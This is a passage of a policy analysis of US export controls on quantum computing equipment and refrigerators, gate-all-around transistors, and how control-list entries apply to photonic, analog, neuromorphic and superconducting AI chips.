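| Origin Wuyuan | 2020 | Superconducting | 6 |
| Zuchongzhi | 2021 | Superconducting | 62 |
| Origin Wukong | 2024 | Superconducting | 72 |
| Tianyan-504 | 2024 | Superconducting | 504 |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 2024 | Superconducting | 105 |
| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | 2025 | Superconducting | 107 |
| Hanyuan-1 | 2025 | Neutral atoms | 100 |

The Zuchongzhi series grew by 43 qubits in the three years to 2024 and by two in the following year. The slowdown may not be due to the controls, because a laboratory can spend a year improving its gates, which the qubit count doesn't measure. There is also little reason to expect the refrigerator controls to have hurt these machines yet. One of today's most advanced commercial refrigerators can support roughly 1,000 physical qubits, according to *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Vidal Bustamante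 and Burke (2026). A laboratory that bought a good Finnish refrigerator in 2022 could probably still use it to cool any of the superconducting processors in the table.

Steady Chinese progress since 2024 doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories may have been using equipment they already had. The controls should matter more when processors become too large for the old refrigerators, or when many more laboratories and companies want refrigerators, but by then Chinese suppliers will have had more time to catch up.

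Experts disagree on the size of the gap between China and the United States in quantum computing, so they can hardly measure how two years of controls have affected it. CSIS notes reports that Zuchongzhi 3.0 and Tianyan-504 rival the best American machines on key measures, but adds that no third party has checked these claims. Vidal Bustamante and Burke put China near parity with the United States, while MERICS's *China leverages AI to make quantum computers more usable* describes it as lagging.

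Hanyuan-1's qubits are single atoms, which lasers can cool without a dilution refrigerator. A subsidiary of China Mobile received one unit, and a buyer in Pakistan ordered another, for more than 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) in total. This line of research began almost twenty years ago, long before the controls, but the controls give Chinese investors another reason to back designs that need less of the restricted equipment. The same may be true of photonic machines. The Beijing company QBoson raised 1 billion yuan in April 2026 for photonic machines that work at room temperature, but they only solve optimization problems, so they can't replace the general-purpose quantum computers that the United States controls.

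### Chinese refrigerators

PostQuantum counts at least ten Chinese makers of dilution refrigerators by 2024 or 2025, up from none in 2021. The table compares three of their systems with two European ones, using figures that come mostly from the makers.

| Refrigerator | Cooling power near 0.1 K | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| QuantumCTek ez-Q Fridge | 450 microwatts | First deliveries in mid-2023 |
| Origin Quantum SL1000 | 1,000 microwatts | Production line running in June 2024 |
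| CASQI four-unit system | 2,000 microwatts | Research paper in December 2025 |
| Oxford Instruments Proteox | More than 850 microwatts | Established product |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | More than 1,000 microwatts | Established product |

The best-known Chinese refrigerator, the ez-Q, falls below the American limit of 600 microwatts, so it is too weak to replace the systems that the 2024 entry covers. QuantumCTek seems unlikely to have stayed below the limit deliberately, a possibility raised in PostQuantum. The limit applies to exports under American rules and gives a Chinese company no reason to sell its domestic customers a weaker machine, and QuantumCTek is also developing a 1,000-microwatt version.

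The SL1000 and the CASQI system are better evidence of substitution. CASQI, which scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2024, ran four cooling units in parallel, so the result isn't directly comparable with a standard commercial product. But the published cooling power is well above the limit.

Laboratories also pay for more than cooling power. Vibration can ruin a qubit's state, and PostQuantum found no published vibration data from any Chinese maker. Many of the advertised temperatures are for an empty refrigerator, without the hundreds of cables and working qubits that heat it up. The Chinese systems have at most two or three years of operating history, compared with more than a decade for the European ones.

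Some customers appear to be buying anyway. Liangyi Technology, one of the start-ups, had revenue of 74 million yuan in 2024, up 177 percent from the year before. Another, Hefei Zhileng, claims it can make 60 refrigerators a year, but that doesn't show how many have been ordered. Vidal Bustamante and Burke judge that the Chinese suppliers' reach "remains limited for now".

### The parts inside the parts

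A Chinese refrigerator can still depend on foreign components. Modern designs use a pulse tube cooler to reach about 4 K before the final stage cools further, and BIS controls the strongest of these coolers separately. PostQuantum identifies Japan's Sumitomo and Cryomech, an American maker that Bluefors now owns, as the dominant suppliers, and found no adequate Chinese equivalent. If that is right, the pulse tube control may be having more effect than the control on complete refrigerators, which gets most of the attention.

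The final stage needs helium-3, a rare form of helium that comes mainly from the decay of tritium in nuclear programs. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that each refrigerator needs 10 to 100 liters, at $2,500 to $3,000 a liter. Zhileng's claimed output of 60 refrigerators would therefore need 600 to 6,000 liters a year. The American reserve supplies 8,000 to 10,000 liters a year to all its users, and a Canadian source adds an estimated 5,000 to 10,000. PostQuantum puts world production at under 200 liters, which contradicts those figures and is a reason to treat its other numbers with some care. On either estimate, China has to import a scarce gas that older rules cover only unevenly, according to the IISS analysis.

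Amplifiers look like another weak point for China. USTC researchers have built parametric amplifiers for their own experiments, but PostQuantum found no Chinese company selling the type used to read many qubits at once.

China is much stronger in control electronics. Origin Quantum launched the fourth version of its Tianji control system in May 2025 and says the system can run more than 500 qubits. MERICS more cautiously thinks it could lay the foundation for mass production of 100-qubit computers. The picture for materials is mixed. Some of the world's capacity to produce purified silicon is in Russia and China, so the American control on it can't cut off the supply.

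A co-founder of Origin Quantum has said that Chinese suppliers developed 80 percent of the Wukong computer, including its chips, operating system and other software. It isn't clear what the percentage measures. A count that includes software can reach 80 percent even if Chinese suppliers made none of the pulse tubes or amplifiers, which the computer needs to run.

### Did the controls create the competitors?

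Huber gives the best explanation of how controls could build up a Chinese industry. Before the restrictions, Chinese suppliers struggled to persuade laboratories to choose an unproven local product over an established foreign one. The controls cut off the foreign products, which gave laboratories a strong reason to help local suppliers fix theirs. Chen Jie, founder of the cryogenics company CSSC Pengli, described a similar effect in 2023. After the United States put the company on the Entity List, Chen called the list an "Honor Roll" and said orders were flooding in.

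Chinese work on refrigerators began before the September 2024 rule, so the rule can't have started it. Chinese media announced a refrigerator from Origin Quantum in October 2023, according to The Quantum Insider, which warned that such claims needed independent confirmation. QuantumCTek announced mass production in February 2024. Also before the rule, a state-owned investor in Hefei gave seed money to the founders of another refrigerator project, who hoped to end China's imports, according to Asia Times.

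The expectation of export controls could have prompted Chinese companies to develop their own quantum refrigerators. CSSC Pengli's parent group approved its quantum refrigerator project in 2018, the year BIS published its list of candidate technologies. Chinese companies then had years to prepare before the control arrived, and British refusals and the first quantum listings gave them further reasons to do so.

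In another case, Peng reported in *China replaces imported quantum computer component with domestic product* that Origin Quantum announced, days after the May 2024 listings, that it could make a high-density microwave module, which carries signals to the qubits and which China had previously imported. The listing almost certainly didn't prompt the company to develop the module, because the work would have taken more than a few days and must have begun earlier. It may have influenced when the company made the announcement.

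The laser market suggests that China would have produced some refrigerator makers even without the 2024 controls. BIS didn't single out lasers among the enabling items that year, yet Shanghai's PreciLasers, founded in 2017, has become a leading supplier of lasers for quantum experiments. Huber reports that it has exported nearly a hundred sets to Harvard. American executives told Vidal Bustamante and Burke that the company rose through state subsidies, preferential purchasing and fast product development, and possibly some reverse engineering. Chinese suppliers can evidently take market share without a new control to push customers toward them. The comparison is rough, since older rules cover some lasers and many of the Chinese buyers were on the Entity List.

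Research on semiconductor sanctions has the same problem. PostQuantum cites a 2025 study in the *Chinese Political Science Review* that found American sanctions on Chinese chips "positively correlated" with the industry's development. But the United States tends to sanction industries that are already advancing quickly, so the correlation would probably appear even if sanctions had no effect.

None of this refutes the usual reply from supporters of controls, that a substitute can arrive later, cost more and work less well. In 2025, China's industry ministry invited companies to develop a refrigerator comparable to leading Western systems by 2026, along with control systems for more than 1,000 qubits. This gives the reply some support, because the ministry would probably not have set that goal if it thought China already had such a refrigerator.

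The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Huber accepts that the controls slow China for now, and the IISS analysts, who broadly see the controls as effective where suppliers are few, also expect them to encourage self-sufficiency. They differ over how long the delay lasts and what the United States loses afterward. Better data could settle part of this disagreement. If Chinese laboratories disclosed what they paid for domestic refrigerators, how long they waited and how often the machines broke down, outsiders could estimate the burden of substitution. Outsiders would learn even more if USTC ran its next leading processor in a Chinese refrigerator with a Chinese pulse tube. But no dataset will show how good Chinese refrigerators would have been in 2026 without the controls.

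### Costs to sellers and researchers

Before the rule, several American experts predicted that it would do more harm than good. In 2022 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, advised against controlling quantum computers "at this time", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Don't Impose Export Controls on Quantum Tech, Research Group Says* (2022). RAND expected controls to slow science and miss the applications that mattered most for defense. CNAS's *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question* (2023) warned that premature controls could handicap American companies. BIS then softened the rule with its general license for foreign staff, so the controls are a weaker test of these predictions than a strict version would have been.

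The most direct evidence of the burden on research is testimony. Carl Williams, a former federal quantum official, told AIP that about half the American quantum workforce is foreign and that the largest group comes from China. Large companies already have export control departments, but a start-up has to pay lawyers to learn what it may show its own employees. Williams gave no figure for the cost. Duke University's *Export Controls and Quantum Technologies*, a project description, treats universities' difficulties as a sign of wider problems, but as a starting point for research rather than a result.

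Export controls can also put the heads of small companies at personal risk. In 2023, before Britain adopted its quantum controls, a customs official warned the head of Cryogenic, a British company, that a previous shipment might have broken the law. Made Here Now (2023) reported that the possible penalties included an unlimited fine and up to ten years in prison. The executive had exported for more than 50 years with few problems.

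Sales figures for the two big European refrigerator makers are hard to interpret. Bluefors had revenue of 217 million euros in 2025, but the total doesn't show what it would have sold to China without the controls. Oxford Instruments had returned its quantum-related business to profit by June 2025 and agreed to sell it to an American company for £60 million, according to an earnings call published by MarketBeat (2025). The group's orders in China grew by 8 percent as it moved to new kinds of customers there. Management presented the sale as a way to raise profit margins, though a critic could say that the controls drove a leading supplier out of the quantum business.

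In the short run, the lost Chinese orders may not have hurt refrigerator makers much. Vidal Bustamante and Burke found average waiting times of six to nine months at the leading suppliers, which suggests that orders from other customers could replace many of them. The bigger danger is that Chinese makers will later compete abroad, as QuantumCTek's team has said it wants to do.

Other problems in the industry can look like effects of export controls. The German-Austrian group ams OSRAM bought Vixar, the only commercial American maker of certain tiny lasers for quantum clocks and sensors, then dropped the product to concentrate on smartphones. American tariffs have raised the price of European components, some of which cost millions of dollars each. China restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025, including ytterbium, which some quantum computers use as qubits, but did so in a much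 wider trade dispute. *Quantum Computing Supply Chain Issues*, Hyperion Research's survey of mostly American companies for the industry consortium QED-C, predicts that the supply chain will remain unsettled for at least several years.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded Vidal Bustamante and Burke's report, which recommends more federal spending on quantum components. Burke is an executive at Beacon Photonics, a start-up that develops optical components for quantum technology and other uses. These ties are a reason to be more careful with the report's recommendations than with its description of how refrigerators work, though they don't make its figures wrong.

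### What governments have learned

The controls may have given the US government useful information even if they haven't stopped anything. Three reporting deadlines under the quantum and GAAFET general licenses have passed, in November 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. Employers must also report departures as they happen. Any benefit from these reports might never become public.

A count of reports would mostly measure paperwork, so judging the system would require knowing how many people it covers, how many later went to work in a restricted country and how often BIS acted on what it learned. The first two figures would also help test BIS's case for leniency toward foreign staff.

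The government can learn about exports too, because export filings show which shipments used License Exception IEC, although these all go to partner countries. BIS has forecast how much paperwork a wider exception would save, but the forecast doesn't show how many applications BIS has approved or refused.

Even detailed totals can mislead. In the letter about Oxford Instruments, Trevelyan pointed out that Britain had issued 947 licenses for dual-use exports to China in 2020, worth £1.6 billion. That total shows that Britain wasn't blocking trade in general, but it doesn't show how it treated refrigerators. Figures for the American controls wouldn't be much use unless they were broken down by entry, destination and outcome.

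### Gate-all-around transistors

The first difficulty in assessing the 2024 GAAFET controls is finding an outcome that only they could have affected. If a Chinese foundry struggles to make GAAFETs, the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 are the more likely cause.

General figures on Chinese chipmaking don't help much in judging the effect of the controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes rapid growth in older types of chip, which don't need GAAFETs. China now has about half the world's capacity to produce them. The paper also cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers would take 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026, but that figure counts chips regardless of the kind of transistor they use.

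The previous generation of transistors is a better guide to what substitution might look like. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer-class chip from SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC had made the chip with older lithography machines by printing fine patterns in several passes, a method that Western experts had thought commercially unviable. The extra passes raise costs and create more chances for defects. The chip therefore supports both the claim that controls fail to stop a determined manufacturer and the reply that they make its products more expensive.

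A Chinese research group could also report a working GAAFET without bringing commercial production much closer. Laboratories can make a few good transistors with slow methods, but a foundry has to make billions on every wafer, and nearly all of them have to work. Better evidence would be the share of usable chips, the cost of each wafer and where the etching tools came from, but companies usually keep this information secret.

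The date a Chinese foundry starts making GAAFET chips won't show whether the controls worked either. TSMC and Intel had access to the best tools and still started volume production more than three years after Samsung's first GAAFET chips. A Chinese foundry could be just as late for ordinary engineering or commercial reasons.

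## Do existing rules already catch AI hardware that is not conventional digital silicon?

Existing rules catch some of this hardware. The main entry for AI chips, 3A090, covers any sufficiently fast digital chip, whatever its material. The original entry, which BIS wrote in October 2022, also counted analog and photonic processing. A year later BIS rewrote it around "digital processing units", and most analog and photonic chips now seem to fall outside it. A much older entry, 4A004, lists neural and optical computers and has no performance threshold, but few of today's devices clearly meet its definitions.

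### Four kinds of processor

Nearly all AI runs on digital chips made of silicon transistors. Most of their work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, an operation called multiply-accumulate. The chips also use a lot of energy moving numbers between memory and the circuits that multiply them. Designers of alternative hardware hope to do the arithmetic with less energy, eliminate the movement, or both.

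Photonic processors represent numbers as properties of light, such as its brightness, and multiply them by passing the light through tiny adjustable components. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter published results from one that ran standard image and language models, and Germany's Q.ANT delivered photonic accelerators to a supercomputing center near Munich. Few customers have tried these early products.

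Analog in-memory processors typically store each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies an input to the cell as a voltage, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell multiplies the input by the weight. A wire connected to many cells adds up their currents. Companies have offered small chips of this kind for cameras and other low-power devices, but none that yet rivals the largest data-center chips.

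Neuromorphic processors imitate neurons, which fire only when enough incoming pulses, or "spikes", push them over a threshold. Many are entirely digital, including Intel's research chip Loihi 2. In 2024 Intel delivered a system with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips to Sandia National Laboratories. A few companies sell much smaller neuromorphic chips for sensors.

Superconducting processors use circuits that lose all electrical resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero. The circuits can switch very fast using very little energy, but they need refrigeration, and engineers have struggled to build enough memory that works at the same temperature. These processors are the least mature of the four and exist mainly as laboratory circuits.

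### Three computers on a 1990s list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's list of December 1998 already covered "systolic array", "neural" and "optical" computers, along with components specially designed for them. ECCN 4A004, the American version of this entry, has no threshold for speed, size or accuracy, so it controls a prototype with ten artificial neurons in the same way as a warehouse-sized machine.

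Unlike 4A004, the neighboring entry for digital computers had a numerical limit in 1998, set at 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Governments have since raised that limit greatly and changed the unit. They also dropped a separate line on graphics accelerators. The three types of computer named in 4A004 have stayed the same, perhaps because the entry has no number that could look outdated.

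The list defines each kind of computer:

- In a systolic array computer, the flow and modification of data are "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user".
- A neural computer mimics one or more neurons. Its distinguishing feature is hardware that can change the weights and the number of connections between its components, based on earlier data.
- An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices".

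The first definition is far from ordinary engineering usage. Engineers use "systolic array" for a grid of simple circuits through which data moves in regular pulses. Google's first tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip, had a 256-by-256 grid of this kind. But the user of a TPU gives it instructions and can't rearrange its logic gates, so it is probably not a systolic array computer in the legal sense. The definition better describes a field-programmable chip, whose logic the user can configure, and the control list has a separate entry for those.

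Loihi 2 comes closer to meeting the definition of a neural computer. It can adjust the strength of its connections as it runs, based on earlier spikes. Whether it can also change their number is arguable, since the chip can reduce a weight to zero, which has much the same effect as removing the connection. A neuromorphic chip that only runs a network trained elsewhere would not meet the definition, because its hardware doesn't change any weights in response to data. A graphics processor can change weights, but it does so in software, so no special hardware distinguishes it.

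Lightmatter's processor meets the first half of the definition of an optical computer, since it uses light to represent data, but it probably doesn't meet the second, which requires "directly coupled" optical devices. That phrase suggests that one optical logic element feeds the next without electronics in between, and Lightmatter's processor uses electronic circuits to read out results, store them and carry out other steps between multiplications. BIS could still argue that the optical parts doing a single multiplication are directly coupled to each other. A machine that did everything with light would clearly qualify, but no company sells one for AI.

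### What 4A004 has done

If a device falls under 4A004, the exporter needs a license for China and many other destinations, although BIS generally approves exports to China for civilian use if the item is controlled only for national security. The matching entries for software and know-how matter more for an immature technology. A start-up with an unpublished design for a neural computer would need a license to explain the design to a Chinese engineer who has no green card, even if the computer were too small to be useful.

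It is hard to find any sign that 4A004 has ever stopped a shipment. This is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the law requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep most licensing information confidential. Officials may also have settled questions about particular devices in private.

The clearest sign that BIS remembers entry 4A004 is from October 2023, when it revised its chip controls. The 2022 rule had applied to items "elsewhere" on the control list that were as powerful as the AI chips in 3A090. Exporters complained that they would have to search the whole list to work out which items this covered. BIS then named nine entries that might contain such items, including 4A004, and added a paragraph ending in "z" to each. A computer in 4A004.z is subject to the stricter licensing rules for AI chips.

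This shows that BIS thought a systolic array, neural or optical computer could be powerful enough to matter for AI, but not that anyone had built or tried to export one. Unlike the Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List, 4A004 carries a license requirement, but it seems to have had about as little influence on exports.

### The chip entry that BIS deleted

Another old entry on the control list, 3A001.a.9, could have covered alternative AI hardware. It consisted of the words "neural network integrated circuits", with no threshold. Read literally, it would have covered the AI circuits in an ordinary phone, so exporters presumably read it more narrowly.

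The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the entry in September 2024 because it considered 3A090 sufficient for AI chips. That made sense for digital chips, since 3A090 has performance limits that an exporter can calculate. But BIS had removed analog processing from 3A090 in October 2023. The deleted entry's wording covered analog chips built to run neural networks, so those chips may no longer fall under either entry.

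The deletion didn't affect 4A004, which still covers components specially designed for a neural computer. An analog chip could therefore qualify if it were specially designed for a machine that changes its own connections. Most commercial analog chips run already trained networks and don't need that ability.

### How 3A090 used to count analog chips

In the original version of 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave analog processing its own paragraph. The technical notes listed processing units that used memristors (resistors whose resistance depends on earlier currents), photonics, analog memory, spikes or magnonics (which uses magnetic waves).

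The original entry measured digital chips by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the number of bits in each operation. An analog signal has no bits, so BIS told exporters to always multiply an analog chip's TOPS by eight, even if the chip was only accurate enough to match four-bit arithmetic.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital processing | TOPS × bits | TOPS × bits, under clearer rules |
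| Analog processing | TOPS × 8 | No longer mentioned |
| Limit | 4,800 | 4,800, or less if the chip packs a lot of performance into a small area |
| Links to other chips | At least 600 gigabytes per second | No condition |

The last row would have excluded some analog chips even in 2022. An in-memory processor computes where its weights are stored, so it may not need such fast links to other chips.

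BIS replaced this text in October 2023 to simplify the calculation, because exporters had complained that there were several ways to do it. The old notes used the longest input or output of an operation as its bit length. Digital chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but add the results into a 32-bit total, so a literal reader could have multiplied the speed by 32 instead of 8 and got four times the intended score.

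The method for counting analog operations assigned 2N − 1 operations to a unit with N inputs each time it updated its output, and it counted each adjustable weight as an input. A column of 256 memory cells that receives 256 signals therefore has 512 inputs, including the 256 weights, and the formula gives 1,023 operations. A manufacturer would advertise about half that number, for 256 multiplications and nearly as many additions.

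BIS didn't mention analog chips when it explained the new paragraphs. It said it was expanding the control to cover more chips that could train advanced AI, so officials probably didn't decide on principle to exempt a class of AI chips. They may have thought analog chips were too immature to matter, or the analog paragraph may simply have disappeared with the formula it depended on.

### Total processing performance

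The 2023 version introduced the measure that BIS still uses, total processing performance (TPP). According to the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, which gives the text in force on August 12, 2026, the formula is:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. The factor of 2 is included because datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is now that of the longer input to the multiplication, so the bit length of the running total no longer affects the result.

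Suppose a conventional chip is rated at 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That is 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. This is exactly the limit, so 3A090 covers the chip. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has the same TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The exporter has to use the theoretical peak, even if the chip never reaches it.

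Suppose an analog chip has the same rating. Under the 2022 text, its score would have been 600 × 8 = 4,800, so 3A090 would have covered it if its links were fast enough. Since the 2023 text took effect, 3A090 has covered only chips with "digital processing units" that reach the limit. A chip that multiplies with currents or light has no such units for that work, so its score appears to be zero.

Conventional chips have moved far above the limit. Google's Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, for example, performs 4,614 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 36,900.

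A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can also fall under the strictest paragraph if its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 meets the test if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. BIS added this test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. But the area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs and GAAFETs. Many analog and photonic chips use older, planar transistors, so their area for this purpose is zero. Their performance density is then undefined, and the entry's technical notes don't cover that case.

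### When a chip is partly digital

The line between digital and analog is less clear in a real product. Almost every analog or photonic chip also contains digital circuits, which control it and do the arithmetic that needs more precision.

A chip might perform 600 trillion analog operations and 50 trillion digital ones per second, all at 8 bits. If only the digital operations count, its total processing performance (TPP) is 400, far below any limit in 3A090. But under the definition of TPP, the exporter must include "all processing units on the integrated circuit". If that phrase covers the analog units, the TPP is 5,200 and the chip needs a license for China.

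The first reading fits the entry better. Under the second, the word "digital" would exclude very few chips, since nearly every chip has some digital circuits, and BIS would have had no reason to remove the analog paragraph. The second reading has some support, because a note to the entry lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that 3A090 includes, without specifying digital ones. A company with such a chip would be wise to ask BIS for an official classification before shipping it to China.

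The November 2026 rule probably didn't settle this question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of it mentions no change to how 3A090 measures performance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) doesn't list one among the main changes either.

### Unconventional but digital

Superconducting processors are the best covered of the four families, although they are the furthest from the market. Most designs are digital, so 3A090 would apply to a fast enough one. An old paragraph, 3A001.d, also covers superconducting digital circuits if the switching delay of each gate multiplied by its power use is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. That limit excludes almost nothing, because a typical superconducting switching event takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 50,000 times less. The 2024 quantum rule added controls on powerful coolers that reach the temperatures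 these processors need.

3A090 is unlikely to cover digital neuromorphic chips, because they are too slow by its measure, TPP. Intel reported that its system at Sandia could perform up to 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 17 trillion per chip, for a TPP of about 139, less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in the entry. The TPP formula also suits spiking chips badly, because it counts only multiplications followed by additions, and a spiking chip often just adds a weight to a total when a spike arrives.

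The gap for photonic chips has probably mattered little so far. Lightmatter reported 65.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for its photonic processor. Even if BIS counted all of those operations as digital, the TPP would be 1,048, which is below every limit. The word "digital" will matter once a photonic or analog chip is several times faster.

### Rules based on the buyer, the use or the factory

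A fast analog chip outside 3A090 falls under 3A991.p rather than EAR99. BIS created 3A991.p in 2022 for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second and don't fit elsewhere, and it doesn't require the operations to be digital. BIS controls these chips only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an exporter needs a license to ship them to Iran or North Korea but not to an ordinary civilian buyer in China.

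The classification still matters because BIS requires a license to send 3A991 items to military users in China, under a rule that doesn't cover EAR99 items. A Chinese laboratory on the Entity List can't freely buy a photonic chip, however the chip is classified.

BIS also restricts chips and computers for supercomputers in China. It defines a supercomputer by its speed at 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. Analog hardware is rarely that precise, so a machine built entirely from analog chips would probably not meet the definition, however good it was at AI. But an exporter would need a license to ship an analog accelerator for a conventional supercomputer in China.

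The November 2026 rule on remote access has the same gap as 3A090. Its license requirement applies when a data center provides companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau with more than 12 million TPP, which equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers only items in 3A090, the related computer entry 4A090 and the "z" paragraphs, and it excludes memory chips. A data center could therefore add any number of purely analog accelerators without getting closer to the 12 million limit.

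The presumption that foundries face for advanced logic chips may catch some unconventional chips by accident. It covers any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer or more advanced process, as well as chips with non-planar transistors. Under the August 2026 text, a foundry could overcome the presumption by packaging the chip outside China and other embargoed countries, if the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or by relying on a datasheet from an approved or authorized designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had extended the more lenient rules on authorized designers from April to December 31, 2026, but in November it narrowed the options for other designers.

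The presumption depends on how the foundry makes the chip, so it could affect an analog processor with a large digital section made on an advanced process. It is unlikely to affect chips made on older processes, which suit many photonic and analog designs. The presumption doesn't apply when an American company exports a finished chip from its own stock.

The table gives the most likely result for each kind of device. "End-use rules" includes those based on the identity of the buyer.

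| Device | 4A004 | 3A090 | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Google TPU | Probably not | Yes | License required |
| Superconducting digital processor | No | If fast enough | License required under 3A001.d |
| Neuromorphic chip that learns as it runs | Arguably | Too slow so far | License possibly required |
| Neuromorphic chip with fixed weights | No | Too slow so far | End-use rules only |
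| Analog in-memory chip with fixed weights | No | Probably not | End-use rules only |
| Photonic accelerator with electronic steps | Probably not | Probably not | End-use rules only |
| All-optical computer | Yes | Probably not | License required |

When only end-use rules cover a device, the know-how for making it can be exported as freely as the device itself. A company that knows how to make a fast photonic accelerator can generally teach the unpublished process to a civilian Chinese manufacturer without a license, as long as the manufacturer isn't on a restricted-party list and the work has no prohibited use. A company with a small superconducting circuit would need a license to teach its process, although its product is probably further from the market.

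## When and how could alternative AI hardware be controlled?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could write an entry for photonic or analog AI chips at any time. In 2024 two senior members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to consider one for silicon photonics, although scientific societies and technology companies had already warned against controlling technologies so early. The earlier cases support drafting a control now, settling the wording with partner governments, and adopting it once somebody shows that the hardware can compete with ordinary AI chips. Even a careful draft would probably cover some harmless telecom parts and leave out some useful accelerators.

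### The request from Congress

Silicon photonics uses standard chipmaking processes to build components on silicon wafers that carry and steer light. In October 2024 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding silicon photonics equipment and products to the control list. Their letter appears in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Encourage Restricting Advanced Photonic Semiconductor Technology to China* (2024).

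The lawmakers feared that China could use photonics to get around the chip controls, "rendering moot the October 7, 2022, export control rules". Those rules restrict access to the tools for making ever smaller transistors, and photonic chips may not need those tools. The lawmakers cited SinTone, a Beijing company whose president claimed that its new production line for photonic chips could operate without restricted foreign technology. They also noted that a Chinese military electronics institute on the Entity List saw immense military potential in photonics.

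The lawmakers took part of their technical case from CSIS's *Controlling Light* but left out its warnings. CSIS concluded that photonic processors can do only a few kinds of calculation and that practical optical computing is "possibly years, if not decades away". It also found the status of SinTone's line unclear, while the lawmakers wrote that the company had built it. If China can make photonic chips with its own tools, a control on American equipment would deny it very little.

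The executive branch has shown interest in alternative AI hardware but has not proposed a control. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) includes "photonic, neuromorphic, and other non-Von Neumann computing modalities" in its list of critical and emerging technologies. (A von Neumann computer keeps its memory separate from its processor.) The list sets research priorities for agencies, and in the same strategy the White House promises to remove outdated export controls that stop American companies from collaborating abroad. BIS has not announced a photonics entry since the lawmakers' letter, though the critical technologies rule it sent for White House review in June 2026 could contain one.

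### The objections

The fullest case against early control came from SPIE (2019), an international society for optics and photonics that represents about 650 companies and 19,000 scientists. SPIE told BIS that a control should start at a measured level of performance, where officials have identified a particular military use or security risk. It argued, without giving figures, that companies rarely invest in a field if they expect every product to need a license, so an early control would send investment abroad.

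Other groups raised similar concerns. Schwarber (2019), in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*, reports that the Optical Society thought that almost all of BIS's 14 categories depended on optics in some way. The National Venture Capital Association warned that start-ups would struggle to get licenses for their foreign staff, and university associations asked BIS to aim controls at particular countries instead of the whole world. IBM supported controls on a narrow list of technologies but wanted a "do no harm principle" for young fields such as quantum computing.

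These groups were answering BIS's very broad 2018 request, so they might accept a narrow entry for fast AI accelerators. But SPIE's test would be hard to apply to such an entry, because an AI chip has no single speed at which military use begins, whereas a missile sensor may become useful to an army at a certain sensitivity. SPIE also wanted any new control to require Wassenaar members' agreement, which today would give Russia a veto.

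Some critics of the existing chip controls think the United States acted too soon and should have kept China dependent on suppliers in democracies, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In photonics, much of the dependence runs the other way. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* reports that the United States is the biggest customer for China's photonics hardware. Much of that trade is in optical transceivers, which convert a chip's electrical signals into light and back so that thousands of AI processors can exchange data.

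American officials have been drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Microsoft, other companies and trade groups pressed them to stop, according to a Reuters report cited in *What Washington risks by tightening tech curbs on China?* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The dispute concerns imports, but companies would have at least as much reason to oppose an export control that risked Chinese retaliation affecting the same parts.

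### How far the quantum comparison holds

The United States could restrict quantum computing through its inputs because a few companies supply the refrigerators, and even fewer supply the coolers inside them. Photonic AI chips have no equivalent bottleneck under American or allied control. CSIS reports that Lightmatter makes its photonic parts with a 90-nanometer process. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, used a decades-old 180-nanometer process to make ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University researchers that combines light and analog electronics.

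The electronics that support photonic chips may be easier to restrict. Lightmatter reportedly uses 12-nanometer chips to support its photonics, and existing rules limit China's ability to make chips that advanced. But Lightelligence, a rival, says that photonics lets it get the performance of 7-nanometer electronics from 28-nanometer chips, which China can make. If that is true for large AI systems, restricting the electronics wouldn't help much either.

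China restricts exports of indium phosphide, one of the scarce materials. High-speed optical chips need it, and photonics has no substitute for it. Yang (2026), in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*, reports that the controls, in force since February 2025, have caused shortages, license delays and sharp price rises. Superconducting processors are closer to the quantum case because they need powerful coolers that BIS already controls.

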